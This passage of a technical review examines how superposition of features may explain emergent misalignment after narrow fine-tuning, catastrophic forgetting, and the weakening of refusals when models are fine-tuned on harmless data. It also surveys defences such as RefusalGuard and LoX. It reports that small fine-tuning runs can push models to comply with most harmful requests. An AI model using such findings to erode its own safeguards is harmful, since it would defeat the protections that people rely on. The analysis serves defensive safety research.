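When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. They found new latents in the same layer that could control it, and penalising these too kept misalignment lower. One possible explanation is that malicious features help with the training task, so gradient descent strengthens others when the penalty blocks the original 20. Another is that longer training takes larger steps along the task features, which increases spillover onto harmful features the penalty doesn't cover.

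Nadaf obtained an even larger reduction by removing a small persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in activation to define the subspace. Removing it reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%.

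The score for following the narrow bad advice also fell, from 0.902 to zero, so the intervention may have prevented the model from learning the bad behaviour at all. Nadaf points out that the two scores come from the same alignment scale, so anything that makes all the answers look better lowers both. The random subspace probably carried much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace, which makes it a weak control.

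Another of Nadaf's measurements gives better evidence about why the harmful features grow. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% harder than the first step on the same code with an educational explanation. The code was identical, so the difference must come from its apparent purpose. This supports the account based on meaning, but most of the push was the same in both cases. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers even harder than insecure code did. General spillover might explain the shared part of the push, though Nadaf leaves its cause open. After full training, the versions of this model trained on educational code gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on insecure code, so the original difference between the two datasets did not recur.

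### Experiments that could separate the explanations

One test would need only existing models. We could measure how much fine-tuning strengthens the insecure-code features on unrelated prompts, multiply each increase by rⱼ·wᵢ, and add the results to predict the change in each toxic feature. If overlap alone is responsible, the prediction should match the measured change, and harmless features with equal overlap should change by the same amount. If the malicious persona is useful for the task, toxic features should grow more than predicted, including those that barely overlap with the insecure-code features.

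This test would still be correlational. Minegishi and colleagues call for an experiment that changes the overlap directly and then measures misalignment. Small networks suit this experiment best because the researcher can control both the training data and the width of the layer. The data could come from artificial authors who write about several topics. In one version, an author who gives bad answers on one topic gives bad answers on all of them. In the other, bad answers on different topics are independent. For each version, the researcher would train networks with narrow and wide layers, then fine-tune them on bad answers about a single topic.

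| | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad answers go together across topics | both explanations predict spread | only the explanation based on meaning predicts spread |
| Bad answers are independent | only packing predicts spread | neither predicts spread |

The researcher would need to train networks from several random seeds, because packing should spread the bad behaviour to different topics in different networks. They would also need to check that the wide layers keep unrelated features nearly perpendicular, and that all the networks learn the original task equally well.

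*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) built a synthetic setting that could support part of this experiment. It varied the share of misaligned examples in the original training data from 32.5% to 100%. Over that range, the ratio of misalignment spread to misalignment on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 for one difficult task. Earlier exposure to bad behaviour can therefore make misalignment from later narrow training spread further. Repeating the experiment at several layer widths would show how much of that spread depends on lack of space.

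## Does crowding of features cause forgetting?

Crowding can make forgetting worse, but experiments so far don't show that it is the main cause. In small networks with known features, forgetting depends mostly on whether and how a new task uses the old features. When researchers tracked a vision model's features through five tasks, the old features mostly became weaker and did not overlap much more than before. Language models can stop showing a skill long before they lose the features behind it.

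### What packing predicts

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, and it still affects language models fine-tuned on one task after another.

Superposition could explain forgetting. If old and new features share dimensions, strengthening the new ones disturbs the readings of the old ones, and the damage should grow with the number of features that share those dimensions.

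The spillover calculation from the previous section makes this prediction more precise. When training takes a step of length 1 along one vector in a tight frame, the squared changes in all the readings add up to n/d. The strengthened feature accounts for 1 of this, so the average squared change in each of the others is

(n/d − 1)/(n − 1) = (n − d)/(d(n − 1)),

which is the square of the Welch bound. In a layer of 2,304 dimensions, the typical change is 0 with 2,304 features, 0.015 with twice as many, and 0.0205 with 65,536.

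Crowding should matter most when a layer first runs out of perpendicular directions. Beyond a few features per dimension, adding more hardly increases the damage to each one, and the layer's width matters much more. Doubling the width of a very crowded layer should halve the average squared change. These estimates apply when each feature is read out using its own vector and the new training doesn't favour or avoid any particular old feature.

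### How a network can lose a feature

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting in terms of changes to individual feature vectors. New training can rotate a vector or change its length. Either change can reduce the feature's allocated capacity (its share of a dimension) or leave the capacity intact but disrupt the readout.

Readout misalignment is the milder problem. Suppose a layer stores two features, with values f₁ and f₂, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later layer reads the first with the vector (1, 0). Training then rotates both directions, to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). They remain perpendicular, so each feature still has a whole dimension to itself, but the old readout now gives 0.6f₁ − 0.8f₂. Changing the readout vector to (0.6, 0.8) recovers f₁ exactly.

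Capacity loss is more serious, and it can come from overlap, when a feature's vector turns towards others, or from fading, when it becomes shorter than the vectors it overlaps with. If the vector shrinks to zero, no later layer can recover the feature from that layer. Fading that stops short of zero doesn't reduce the capacity of a feature that is perpendicular to all the others, because a later layer can compensate by reading it more strongly.

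When a layer has room to spare, later layers can correct for overlap between features. The "cat" and "happy" vectors from the first section overlap by 0.6, which gives each a capacity of only 0.74, yet a suitable readout recovers both values exactly. Masip and colleagues therefore go too far in treating any loss of capacity as damage that later layers can't repair. But when a layer has more features than dimensions, a linear readout can't recover all their values exactly, so whether the damage can be repaired depends partly on crowding.

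### A model with known features

Masip and colleagues use the "feature-reader model" to find out when training damages old features. The activation is the usual sum h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ, and a probe q turns it into an answer, ŷ = q·h. Training on a new task adjusts the probe and the feature vectors to reduce ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the correct answer.

Three quantities determine how the vectors move:

- The contribution βᵢ is the average of y·fᵢ over the new task's data. It is positive if feature i tends to accompany high answers and negative if it accompanies low ones.
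- The co-activation Mᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ over the same data. It is zero if features i and j are never active together.
- The alignment γᵢ = q·wᵢ gives the strength with which the probe reads feature i. It depends only on the probe and the feature vector.

On one input, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is (ŷ − y)fᵢq. Since ŷ = Σⱼ γⱼfⱼ, averaging over the data gives the change in wᵢ after one training step of size η:

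Δwᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼMᵢⱼ − βᵢ) q.

The expression in brackets is the average product of the network's error and the feature's value. So a feature vector moves only if the feature is active when the network makes errors, and it moves along the probe's direction.

If the new task never activates feature i, then βᵢ and every Mᵢⱼ are zero, so wᵢ doesn't change, however crowded the layer is. Weight decay is an exception, because it shrinks all weights slightly at every step, including those that store inactive features. The new task's vectors may grow and overlap with wᵢ, which lowers feature i's allocated capacity, but this doesn't hurt performance on the old task's inputs if the new features are inactive there.

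The worst case is a feature that both tasks activate but use in conflicting ways. For example, suppose a feature has the value 1 on every input and the vector (1, 0). The old task's probe is also (1, 0), so it outputs 1. The new task's probe starts at (0.5, 0.5), so it first outputs 0.5. If the correct output is 1, a step of size 0.1 moves the feature vector to (1.025, 0.025). If the correct output is −1, the error is three times as large and the vector moves to (0.925, −0.075). The old probe's output then drops to 0.925, and it will keep falling as training continues.

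A feature can also be active but irrelevant to the new task, so βᵢ is about zero. Training then reduces the probe's response to it, and no term in the loss keeps the feature readable.

### Equal crowding, unequal forgetting

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on networks that store 80 features in 20 dimensions. The networks learned five tasks in turn, with five probes for each task. In one version, all features could be active in every task, but each task's answers depended only on that task's features. In the other, only the task's own features could be active. The first version caused far more forgetting, through both overlap and fading.

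Both versions have four features per dimension, so the number of stored features can't explain the difference. But the version with separate features also has fewer active at a time, which reduces interference. A cleaner comparison keeps all the features active in both tasks and varies only their roles. In that comparison, the network lost 21% of its original accuracy on old tasks when features kept their roles, 33% when the roles were reversed, and 36% when the new roles were unrelated to the old ones.

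Training a new probe removed much of the forgetting. When features kept their roles, almost all of it disappeared, because the new task had lengthened the vectors and made the old probes' outputs too large. When the roles were reversed, forgetting fell from 0.33 to 0.16. The rest occurred even though the features' capacities and lengths had increased, apparently because training had changed which features overlapped with which. A probe that relied on two features cancelling each other's interference no longer works if their overlap changes sign. Capacity alone therefore doesn't fully measure what a later layer can read.

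Forgetting got worse as probes were added, with features losing capacity through both overlap and fading. Each probe moves the active features along its own direction, so a feature avoids this only if its vector is perpendicular to every probe's direction. With p probes in d dimensions, the space of such vectors may have only d − p dimensions. In 20 dimensions, five probes leave 15, and 20 probes can leave none.

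Depth also increased forgetting, even without nonlinear steps between the layers. Part of the reason may be that small losses multiply. If each of five layers passes on 90% of a feature's strength, only 59% remains after the fifth. Depth also removes the protection that separate features provide in the one-layer model, where each feature vector has its own parameters. In a deeper network, all features pass through the same later weight matrices, and a new task can change those matrices without activating the old features. In the experiments, deep networks forgot even when the tasks used separate features. The old vectors kept most of their capacity but became longer, so the old probes gave wrong readings.

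This matters for real networks, which are deep and share their weights among all features. The simple model gives good reason to expect less forgetting between tasks with separate features, but not to expect complete protection. These experiments also leave the original prediction largely untested, because a test of crowding would vary only the number of features per dimension and keep the tasks and the features' activity fixed.

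### Fading in a vision model

Masip and colleagues also studied a small Vision Transformer, an image model that processes pictures as sequences of patches. It had six layers of 128 dimensions and learned the ten image classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset in five tasks of two classes each, such as dogs and trucks. Each task had its own output head, the final readout that chooses between the two classes.

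After training, they fitted a crosscoder to the five successive versions of the model and followed the five most important latents of each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell as the model learned new ones. To measure overlap separately from fading, they calculated each latent's capacity with all vectors scaled to length 1. This normalised capacity stayed largely stable, so the directions of the old features had not become much more crowded. The features had faded, though, as their vectors had generally become shorter.

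They then tried to repair the readout by building new heads from the latents' current directions, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy only for the first task, which shared features with the second. If rotation had been the main problem, the other tasks should have recovered too.

The evidence for fading has some weaknesses. If all features faded by the same factor, a head without constant terms would still choose the same class, so the fading must have been uneven or must have left the features weak compared with other activity. Training a new head would show more directly how much information remained. The crosscoder's training also penalized vector lengths, which causes shrinkage and could exaggerate the fading. With 192 latents for 128 dimensions, the crosscoder could find at most 1.5 features per dimension, so it was poorly suited to detecting severe crowding.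 The experiment covers four random seeds of one small model.

The result also depends on the model's output head. When Masip and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single head for all ten classes, lengths fell less sharply and normalised capacity fell more, so overlap played a larger part. According to their theory, this may be because training on the new classes also teaches the head to give low scores to the old ones, which pushes any shared active features away from the directions the old classes need. With the usual classification loss, this push is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to an old class, so it weakens as the model becomes confident about the new ones.

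Other image networks show less permanent damage. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a network's activations after one task and reused it after later tasks. Many latents seemed to have disappeared, but many of these returned when the researchers fitted a single linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. With one training method that preserves the model's earlier outputs, almost none remained missing after a second task on the tiny-ImageNet dataset. Recovery was less complete after more tasks.

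This conflicts with the Vision Transformer result less than it seems to. A linear map can both undo a rotation and amplify a faded feature, so some of the features that returned may have been faded ones. The two studies also used different networks and training methods.

### Strong features survive overlap

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, measured strength and overlap together. A fixed random network turned 50 known features into signals of 2,000 numbers each. A second network compressed these signals into a small layer, with nine or five dimensions in some versions, and learned to classify them. Each successive task used a separate group of features that outnumbered the layer's dimensions.

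Because the researchers generated the data, they could present one feature at a time and record the resulting activation as its vector wᵢ. They defined the feature's strength as the length |wᵢ|, and its overlap as

Tᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)²/|wᵢ|² over all j ≠ i.

They then fitted an equation for how fast each feature's strength changed, given its current strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared. Weak features with high overlap lost strength fastest. Strong features were much more resistant, even at high overlap, and features became more stable with time.

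We can express this result in terms of allocated capacity, which in this notation is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|²/(|wᵢ|² + Tᵢ).

At an overlap of 3, a feature of strength 1 has a capacity of 0.25, and a feature of strength 3 has 0.75. The vulnerable features are therefore those with little capacity. This fits Masip and colleagues' account and explains why overlap alone predicts forgetting poorly, since sparser features in these networks overlapped more but also tended to be stronger.

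The networks used replay, so every training step mixed stored examples from earlier tasks with new ones. Replay keeps retraining the old features, so the survival of strong ones may depend on it. The study also measured forgetting as a loss of length, which isn't the same as a loss of accuracy. The fitted equations, with terms up to the tenth power, varied between runs, although the researchers report that the main pattern was stable. The results show that, at this scale, overlap can be harmless for strong features that replay keeps retraining, but the study didn't test ordinary fine-tuning without old data.

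### Does a wider network forget less?

If packing is the main cause of forgetting, wider layers should forget less. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) found that increasing width reduced forgetting by a surprisingly large amount across several architectures and benchmarks. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (Guha and Lakshman, 2024) confirmed the benefit in theory and experiment but found that it shrinks as networks get wider.

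Packing predicts diminishing returns from width, since the average squared change falls as 1/d. But Guha and Lakshman's proof relies instead on the observation that the weights of wider networks move less from their starting values during training. Smaller weight changes lead to less forgetting whether or not the network's features overlap.

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by comparing two ways of scaling a network's outputs and learning rate with its width. They trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, again as a sequence of tasks. Under the first scaling, wider networks train more "lazily", meaning that they fit the data while their internal features hardly move. Under the second, features move by a similar amount at every width. Greater width reduced forgetting only under the first scaling. Under the second,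 the forgetting curves of the wider networks almost coincided.

This counts against packing as the main cause in these networks. A wider network might store more features, but even with the same number of features per dimension, the average squared change should still fall as 1/d. However, nobody counted the features. If the networks had fewer features than dimensions, crowding may have been too slight to matter at any width.

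Graldi and colleagues also kept width fixed and varied how much the features changed. Forgetting rose sharply once the features changed more than a certain amount, and networks whose features changed a little had the best final accuracy. Their explanation reconciles earlier findings that seemed to conflict. One was that longer training removes the benefit of width, which fits because longer training gives the features more time to change.

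*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that forgetting became more severe as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. This may be because the larger models started with better scores and so had more to lose. Larger models also usually have more layers as well as wider ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of width itself.

### Repeated edits to stored facts

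The most direct argument that superposition causes forgetting in language models comes from knowledge editing, which changes a single fact by altering a weight matrix. Popular methods work well for one edit but ruin a model after dozens or hundreds. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this failure to superposition, based on a derivation from the formula behind these methods.

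The formula treats the matrix as a table that returns a value vector for each key vector, where the key stands for something like a person's name. An edit changes the value for key kₑ by a vector δ. It also changes the value for every other key kⱼ by pδ, where

p = (kₑᵀA⁻¹kⱼ)/(kₑᵀA⁻¹kₑ)

and A is the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys. The side effect is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after whitening, a transformation that makes the keys vary equally in all directions. With many edits, the side effects add up.

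Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 facts in GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and Llama models. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. The values were more concentrated around zero in larger models, which they attribute to greater storage capacity. Random vectors would also overlap less in wider layers, and whitening pushes any set of vectors towards an even spread. The trend is therefore weak evidence that models arrange facts to avoid interference.

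The largest overlaps may have little to do with lack of space. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", so an edit that changes one man's native language to French would do the same to the other. It was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The names in each pair end in the same characters, and an early layer may not yet distinguish names that end in the same token. Each key is also a whole activation, so two keys can overlap because they share features, even if those features are perpendicular to one another.

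The derivation proves that overlapping keys make edits interfere with each other. It doesn't show that this interference causes the collapse after many edits. Testing that would require reducing the overlap and checking whether the model withstands more edits before it collapses. The derivation also doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning, where gradient descent can adjust many layers at once and correct side effects that appear in the training data.

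*From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives more indirect evidence, from ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B on sequences of tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard defence against forgetting, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. With a weak penalty, the model still lost about 10% of its score on each task, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this made it much worse at learning new tasks.

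The researchers argue that each weight serves many unrelated features, so protecting it for one task restricts the others too. When they protected one task's important weights, this constrained other tasks' features 91% to 96% as strongly as the task's own. Protecting SAE latents instead reduced this to between 43% and 61%. A linear classifier also identified the latents relevant to a task fairly well, but it did no better than chance at identifying the relevant neurons.

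These results show that neurons and weights are poor units for protecting knowledge, but not that the layer is crowded. As the first section showed, rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features stay perpendicular. The same mixing would defeat a method that protects individual weights. Protecting latents seems to help in practice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had already found in *SAE-FD* that a related method reduced forgetting more than other penalties on change did.

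### Hidden first, lost later

A language model can appear to have forgotten something that it still represents. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed the apparent forgetting and the loss of the representation separately. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the ways each symbol could expand, for example three of six.

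The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the context, the models still treated it as equivalent to the ones they had kept and used it to predict the next symbol. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two losses also depended differently on the learning rate. Tripling it made the behaviour change about three times sooner, but the internal representations were lost about nine times sooner. This is expected if the first comes from a steady push and the second from random drift. The optimiser takes steps of roughly fixed size η, so t steps in the same direction move a weight by ηt, while t steps in random directions typically move it by only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random drift.

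In a further test, Luo and colleagues removed the training pressure on outputs the model had already suppressed. The representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression wasn't the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the decay, while strong enough weight decay made it happen sooner.

They found a similar sequence in a transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only afterwards. If French returned to the training data before they deteriorated, the model recovered it immediately. If French returned later, the model relearned it much more slowly. Two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same delay between the two changes only in some cases.

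The early stage resembles readout misalignment, because the information remains and a little training recovers it, while the later stage resembles a loss of capacity. But Luo and colleagues did not measure feature lengths or overlaps, and random drift would degrade unused representations even in a layer with spare capacity. Crowding might speed up this degradation by leaving less margin for error. Testing this would require tracking the same drift in layers of different widths.

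## Why does fine-tuning on a new task weaken safety behaviour?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. Weight updates in random directions would almost never disturb refusal, so the new training must affect it systematically. One theory is that the curvature of the new task's loss causes this, but no one has measured the quantity the theory depends on. After fine-tuning, the models studied so far still encode whether a request is harmful, but the signals behind refusal are weaker or are outweighed by other signals. Methods that protect these signals prevent much of the damage, but they usually lower the score on the new task by a few points.

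### Refusals after harmless training

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions could weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 harmless instructions with answers. The model then complied with 75% of harmful test requests, up from 6%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compliance rose from 7% to 64%. Extra refusal training beforehand lowered the initial compliance rate to 0% but did not prevent the sharp rise after fine-tuning.

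Guo and colleagues argue that general ability suffered much less than safety. This holds for Qwen, which fell from 74% to 70% on MMLU, a broad four-choice knowledge test. Llama fell from 69% to 55%, losing almost a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its safety loss may be part of more general damage.

Some researchers attribute the weakening to training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 examples with the least conflict, by one common measure, it still complied with 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after fine-tuning on random examples. Conflicting examples therefore make the problem worse but aren't necessary for it.

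How much safety behaviour is lost also depends on the model and the data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained models on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. Harmful answers rose from 10% to 20% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13% to 25% in Qwen2.5-7B, but did not rise in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. Unlike emergent misalignment, this effect occurs without bad answers in the training data.

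### Why an update should miss the safety directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rejects the reassuring argument that fine-tuning should barely affect safety, after first stating it as a theorem. Suppose a model has N weights, and safety depends on m perpendicular directions in weight space. On average, a random update of length 1 spreads its squared length evenly over all N dimensions, so the expected share in the safety directions is m/N, which is small when m is much smaller than N.

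For 8 billion weights and 1,000 safety directions, this share is one eight-millionth, which corresponds to a length of about 0.00035. If all the safety directions are equally sensitive and no other direction affects safety, the expected harm is also one eight-millionth of the harm from a step of the same length along one safety direction.

The result depends heavily on m. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment by Boyi Wei and colleagues in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed the model's safety behaviour. If the safety directions filled 3% of the space, a random update would have about 17% of its length in those directions. Gradient descent computes real updates to reduce the new task's loss, so they aren't random.

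### Directions in weights and in activations

The packing limits in earlier sections apply to directions in the space of activations. They don't determine how many weight directions affect safety.

A single weight matrix shows how the two spaces are related. Adding uvᵀ to the matrix, where u and v are vectors, changes its output for an input x by (v·x)u. The activation therefore moves along u whenever the input has a component along v. The inner product of two such changes, u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, is (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂).

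Fine-tuning on a new task can weaken refusal even if its weight update is perpendicular to the one from safety training. Suppose both updates change the matrix's output along the refusal direction, but in response to perpendicular inputs. The updates are then perpendicular in weight space, even though they move the activation along the same line. If a harmful request contains both inputs, the fine-tuning update can cancel the effect of safety training.

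Chance overlaps are also much larger in activation space than in weight space. In 4,096 dimensions, about 3% of the length of a random shift lies within a region of four directions, roughly 90 times the figure given above for weights.

### How curvature could bend the path

Springer and colleagues accept that the first training step may miss the safety directions. They argue that later steps can still turn towards them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Let θ be the list of weights, g the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. After a short training time t,

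θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

Even if g is perpendicular to every safety direction, Hg may not be.

Suppose a model has one weight x for the new task and one weight y for safety, both starting at 0, and the new task's loss is −x + 0.2xy. The first gradient is (−1, 0), so training initially increases x and doesn't change y. Once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the new task's loss, so training lowers y too. After time t, x is about t and y is about −0.1t². If the safety loss is 50y², it is about 0.03 at t = 0.5 and about 0.5 at t = 1, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

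The general theorem has three conditions:

- The safety loss curves sharply along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest.
- The first gradient of the new task is nearly perpendicular to those directions.
- The vector Hg has a substantial component along them, whose size, weighted by the curvature of the safety loss, is at least γ.

Springer and colleagues conclude that the weights drift into the safety directions in proportion to t², and that the safety loss grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴. They assume that training follows the gradient continuously and that the original model is already optimal for every safety skill. An appendix weakens the second assumption.

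The argument depends mostly on the third condition, and the theory gives no reason to expect that condition to hold. If Hg pointed in a random direction, it would miss the safety directions just as a random g would. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ in any model, because the calculation takes too much compute. The loss of safety they call inevitable is so only for models and tasks that meet the third condition.

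The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. It approximates the safety loss by a quadratic, with an error of up to a constant times t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can exceed the t⁴ term that the theorem is supposed to establish. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

### What the weight experiments test

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler idea, that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights further along sensitive directions. They estimated these directions with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated the overlap score ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the total change in the weights.

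The score was generally higher after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or openly harmful answers than after full fine-tuning on harmless data. It did not clearly identify one set of harmless-looking examples chosen to damage safety, and it did not track harmfulness when fine-tuning used low-rank adapters. The score also grows with the size of the update, so a large update can score high even if its direction is not dangerous.

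The damage varied widely. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised the harmfulness score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 1.24 to 3.42, on a scale from 1 to 5. The same training raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only from 1.11 to 1.38. When the Llama model was fine-tuned with an adapter instead, it scored 1.10, slightly better than before training. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that degradation is unavoidable.

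Guo and colleagues measured curvature before and after harmless fine-tuning. In one weight matrix of the last layer, it rose 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the final steps towards refusal fragile. However, they calculated the curvature from gradients of the log-probability of a fixed refusal. These gradients are close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse, and they grow as refusal becomes less likely. The increase may therefore result from the lost refusals rather than cause them.

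### Changes in the refusal region

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) look for the damage in activations. They represent refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a cone, the set of all combinations of four perpendicular directions with no negative coefficients. They distinguish three changes: activations on harmful requests can drift away from the original cone, the cone itself can turn or change shape, and the new task's updates can push along it.

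They call the last change task–safety interference. It measures the fraction of an update's length that lies in the refusal region, so it is different from interference between active features. The table compares ordinary training with RefusalGuard, their protective method, which penalises updates in that region. Both methods train small edits to the activations and keep the original weights frozen.

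| Measure | Original model | Ordinary training | RefusalGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between an activation and its projection onto the original region | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Turning of the region itself | 0 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Share of coordinates held by the largest one | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Fraction of the update's length in the region | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Harmful answers | 7% | 41% | 12% |

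The second row is 1 minus the average cosine between the old and new regions, so 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The third row shows that activations came to rely mainly on one of the four directions. The fourth row is evidence of a systematic effect, because a random update would have only about 0.03 of its length in the region.

These measurements come from training on ten harmful examples, so harmless training may change the region differently. The region may also contain more than refusal, such as a large component that most activations share. A cosine of 0.91 means that four directions hold 83% of an activation's squared length, which is a lot for an activation that must also represent the request's topic, wording and context.

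### Does the model still recognise harm?

Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on each model before and after reasoning training. One distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and its accuracy stayed at 0.98 in both the 3B and the 7B model. The other used only harmful requests and predicted whether the model would refuse. After reasoning training, it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harmful requests but no longer act on that information.

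The first result shows that the information is still readable, but its direction may have changed, because the researchers fitted a new probe to each model and a new probe can detect a feature in a new direction. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in vocabulary and topic, so the probe may use information that plays no part in refusal. Applying the original model's probe unchanged to the fine-tuned model would better test whether the feature's direction has changed.

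The second result is weaker than it looks. The original 3B model complied with only about 26 of the 300 harmful requests, so always guessing "refuse" would have been about 91% accurate, and the probe did only slightly better. After training, the model still refused about four fifths of the requests.

The decision may also have moved to a later point in the answer. Both probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, but after training, the 3B model wrote out its reasoning first in 46% of answers. It gave harmful answers in 42% of those cases, compared with 2% when it answered directly. The 7B model showed a similar gap. If the decision happens during this reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt can't detect it.

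Guo and colleagues provide better evidence that refusal can remain available. They applied the model's final readout to the activations of earlier layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal appeared earlier and became stronger. Ten safety examples were then enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. This quick recovery is consistent with readout misalignment, where a feature survives but later layers decode it incorrectly.

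They also copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the difference between the refusal and compliance signals. Only a rescaling and the final readout follow that layer, so replacing its output should restore nearly all of the difference wherever the change began. The result therefore doesn't show that the last layer caused the damage.

Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to change how models use information about harm more than it erases that information. The features behind refusal may still change direction or weaken, since they are separate from the features for recognising harm.

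### Do reasoning and refusal share directions?

Zhu and colleagues also tested an idea close to the packing account. They estimated a safety direction by subtracting the average activation after compliant answers from the average after refusals, and a reasoning direction in the same way from correct and incorrect solutions. After they rescaled the activations to vary equally in all directions, the cosine between the safety and reasoning directions averaged about −0.13 through the middle and later layers. Training that improves reasoning might therefore push activations slightly away from refusal.

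The reasoning direction may partly reflect a difference in writing style, because the correct solutions were reference answers while the incorrect ones were the model's own. In the 7B model, activations moved away from safety in all five layers the researchers identified as most relevant, but in the 3B model they moved away in some layers and towards safety in others. An overlap between two averaged directions doesn't show that the layer lacked room to keep them separate.

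### A few directions in the weights

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original weights from the safety-trained weights in each matrix and split the difference into components of the form s·uvᵀ, ordered by their strength s. In a Llama-2-7B model, keeping only the six strongest components of each matrix's change preserved almost all of the model's refusals. Safety training changed many weights, but most of its measured effect came from a few directions per matrix.

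Perin and colleagues then measured what fraction of the total weight change lay in the space of the strongest components. Further fine-tuning reduced this fraction, and models that kept more of it lost less safety. Perin and colleagues interpret the reduction as erosion of the safety directions, but the fraction can also fall when fine-tuning leaves those directions untouched. If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular change as large as the whole safety change, the fraction falls by 29% because the total has grown.

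Perin and colleagues' protective method, LoX, enlarges the strongest components before anyone fine-tunes the model. In the main experiment, it multiplied the top six components by 2.25. They mapped the rate of harmful answers around the original model and found that the model was in a narrow safe region, where a small step could make it unsafe. LoX moved the model to a wider safe region, where the same fine-tuning step no longer made it unsafe. A larger safety margin would explain this result whether or not features compete for space.

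### What protection costs

The safety-direction penalty of Zhu and colleagues raises the training loss for any movement along the safety direction in selected layers. The table shows how this method, RefusalGuard and LoX performed when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Each arrow runs from the result without the protection to the result with it. The studies used different test requests, so the rows are not directly comparable.

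| Protection | Model and new data | Harmful answers | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefusalGuard | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 36% → 3.5% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| RefusalGuard | Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 35% → 4% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| Safety-direction penalty | Qwen2.5-3B, reasoning | 20.3% → 10.0% | 28.6% → 25.9% |
| Safety-direction penalty | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 25.3% → 11.3% | 35.7% → 31.3% |
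| LoX | Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 11% → 0% | 37.1% → 36.5% |
| LoX | Llama-2-7B, general instructions | 52% → 7% | helpfulness 2.07 → 2.23 |

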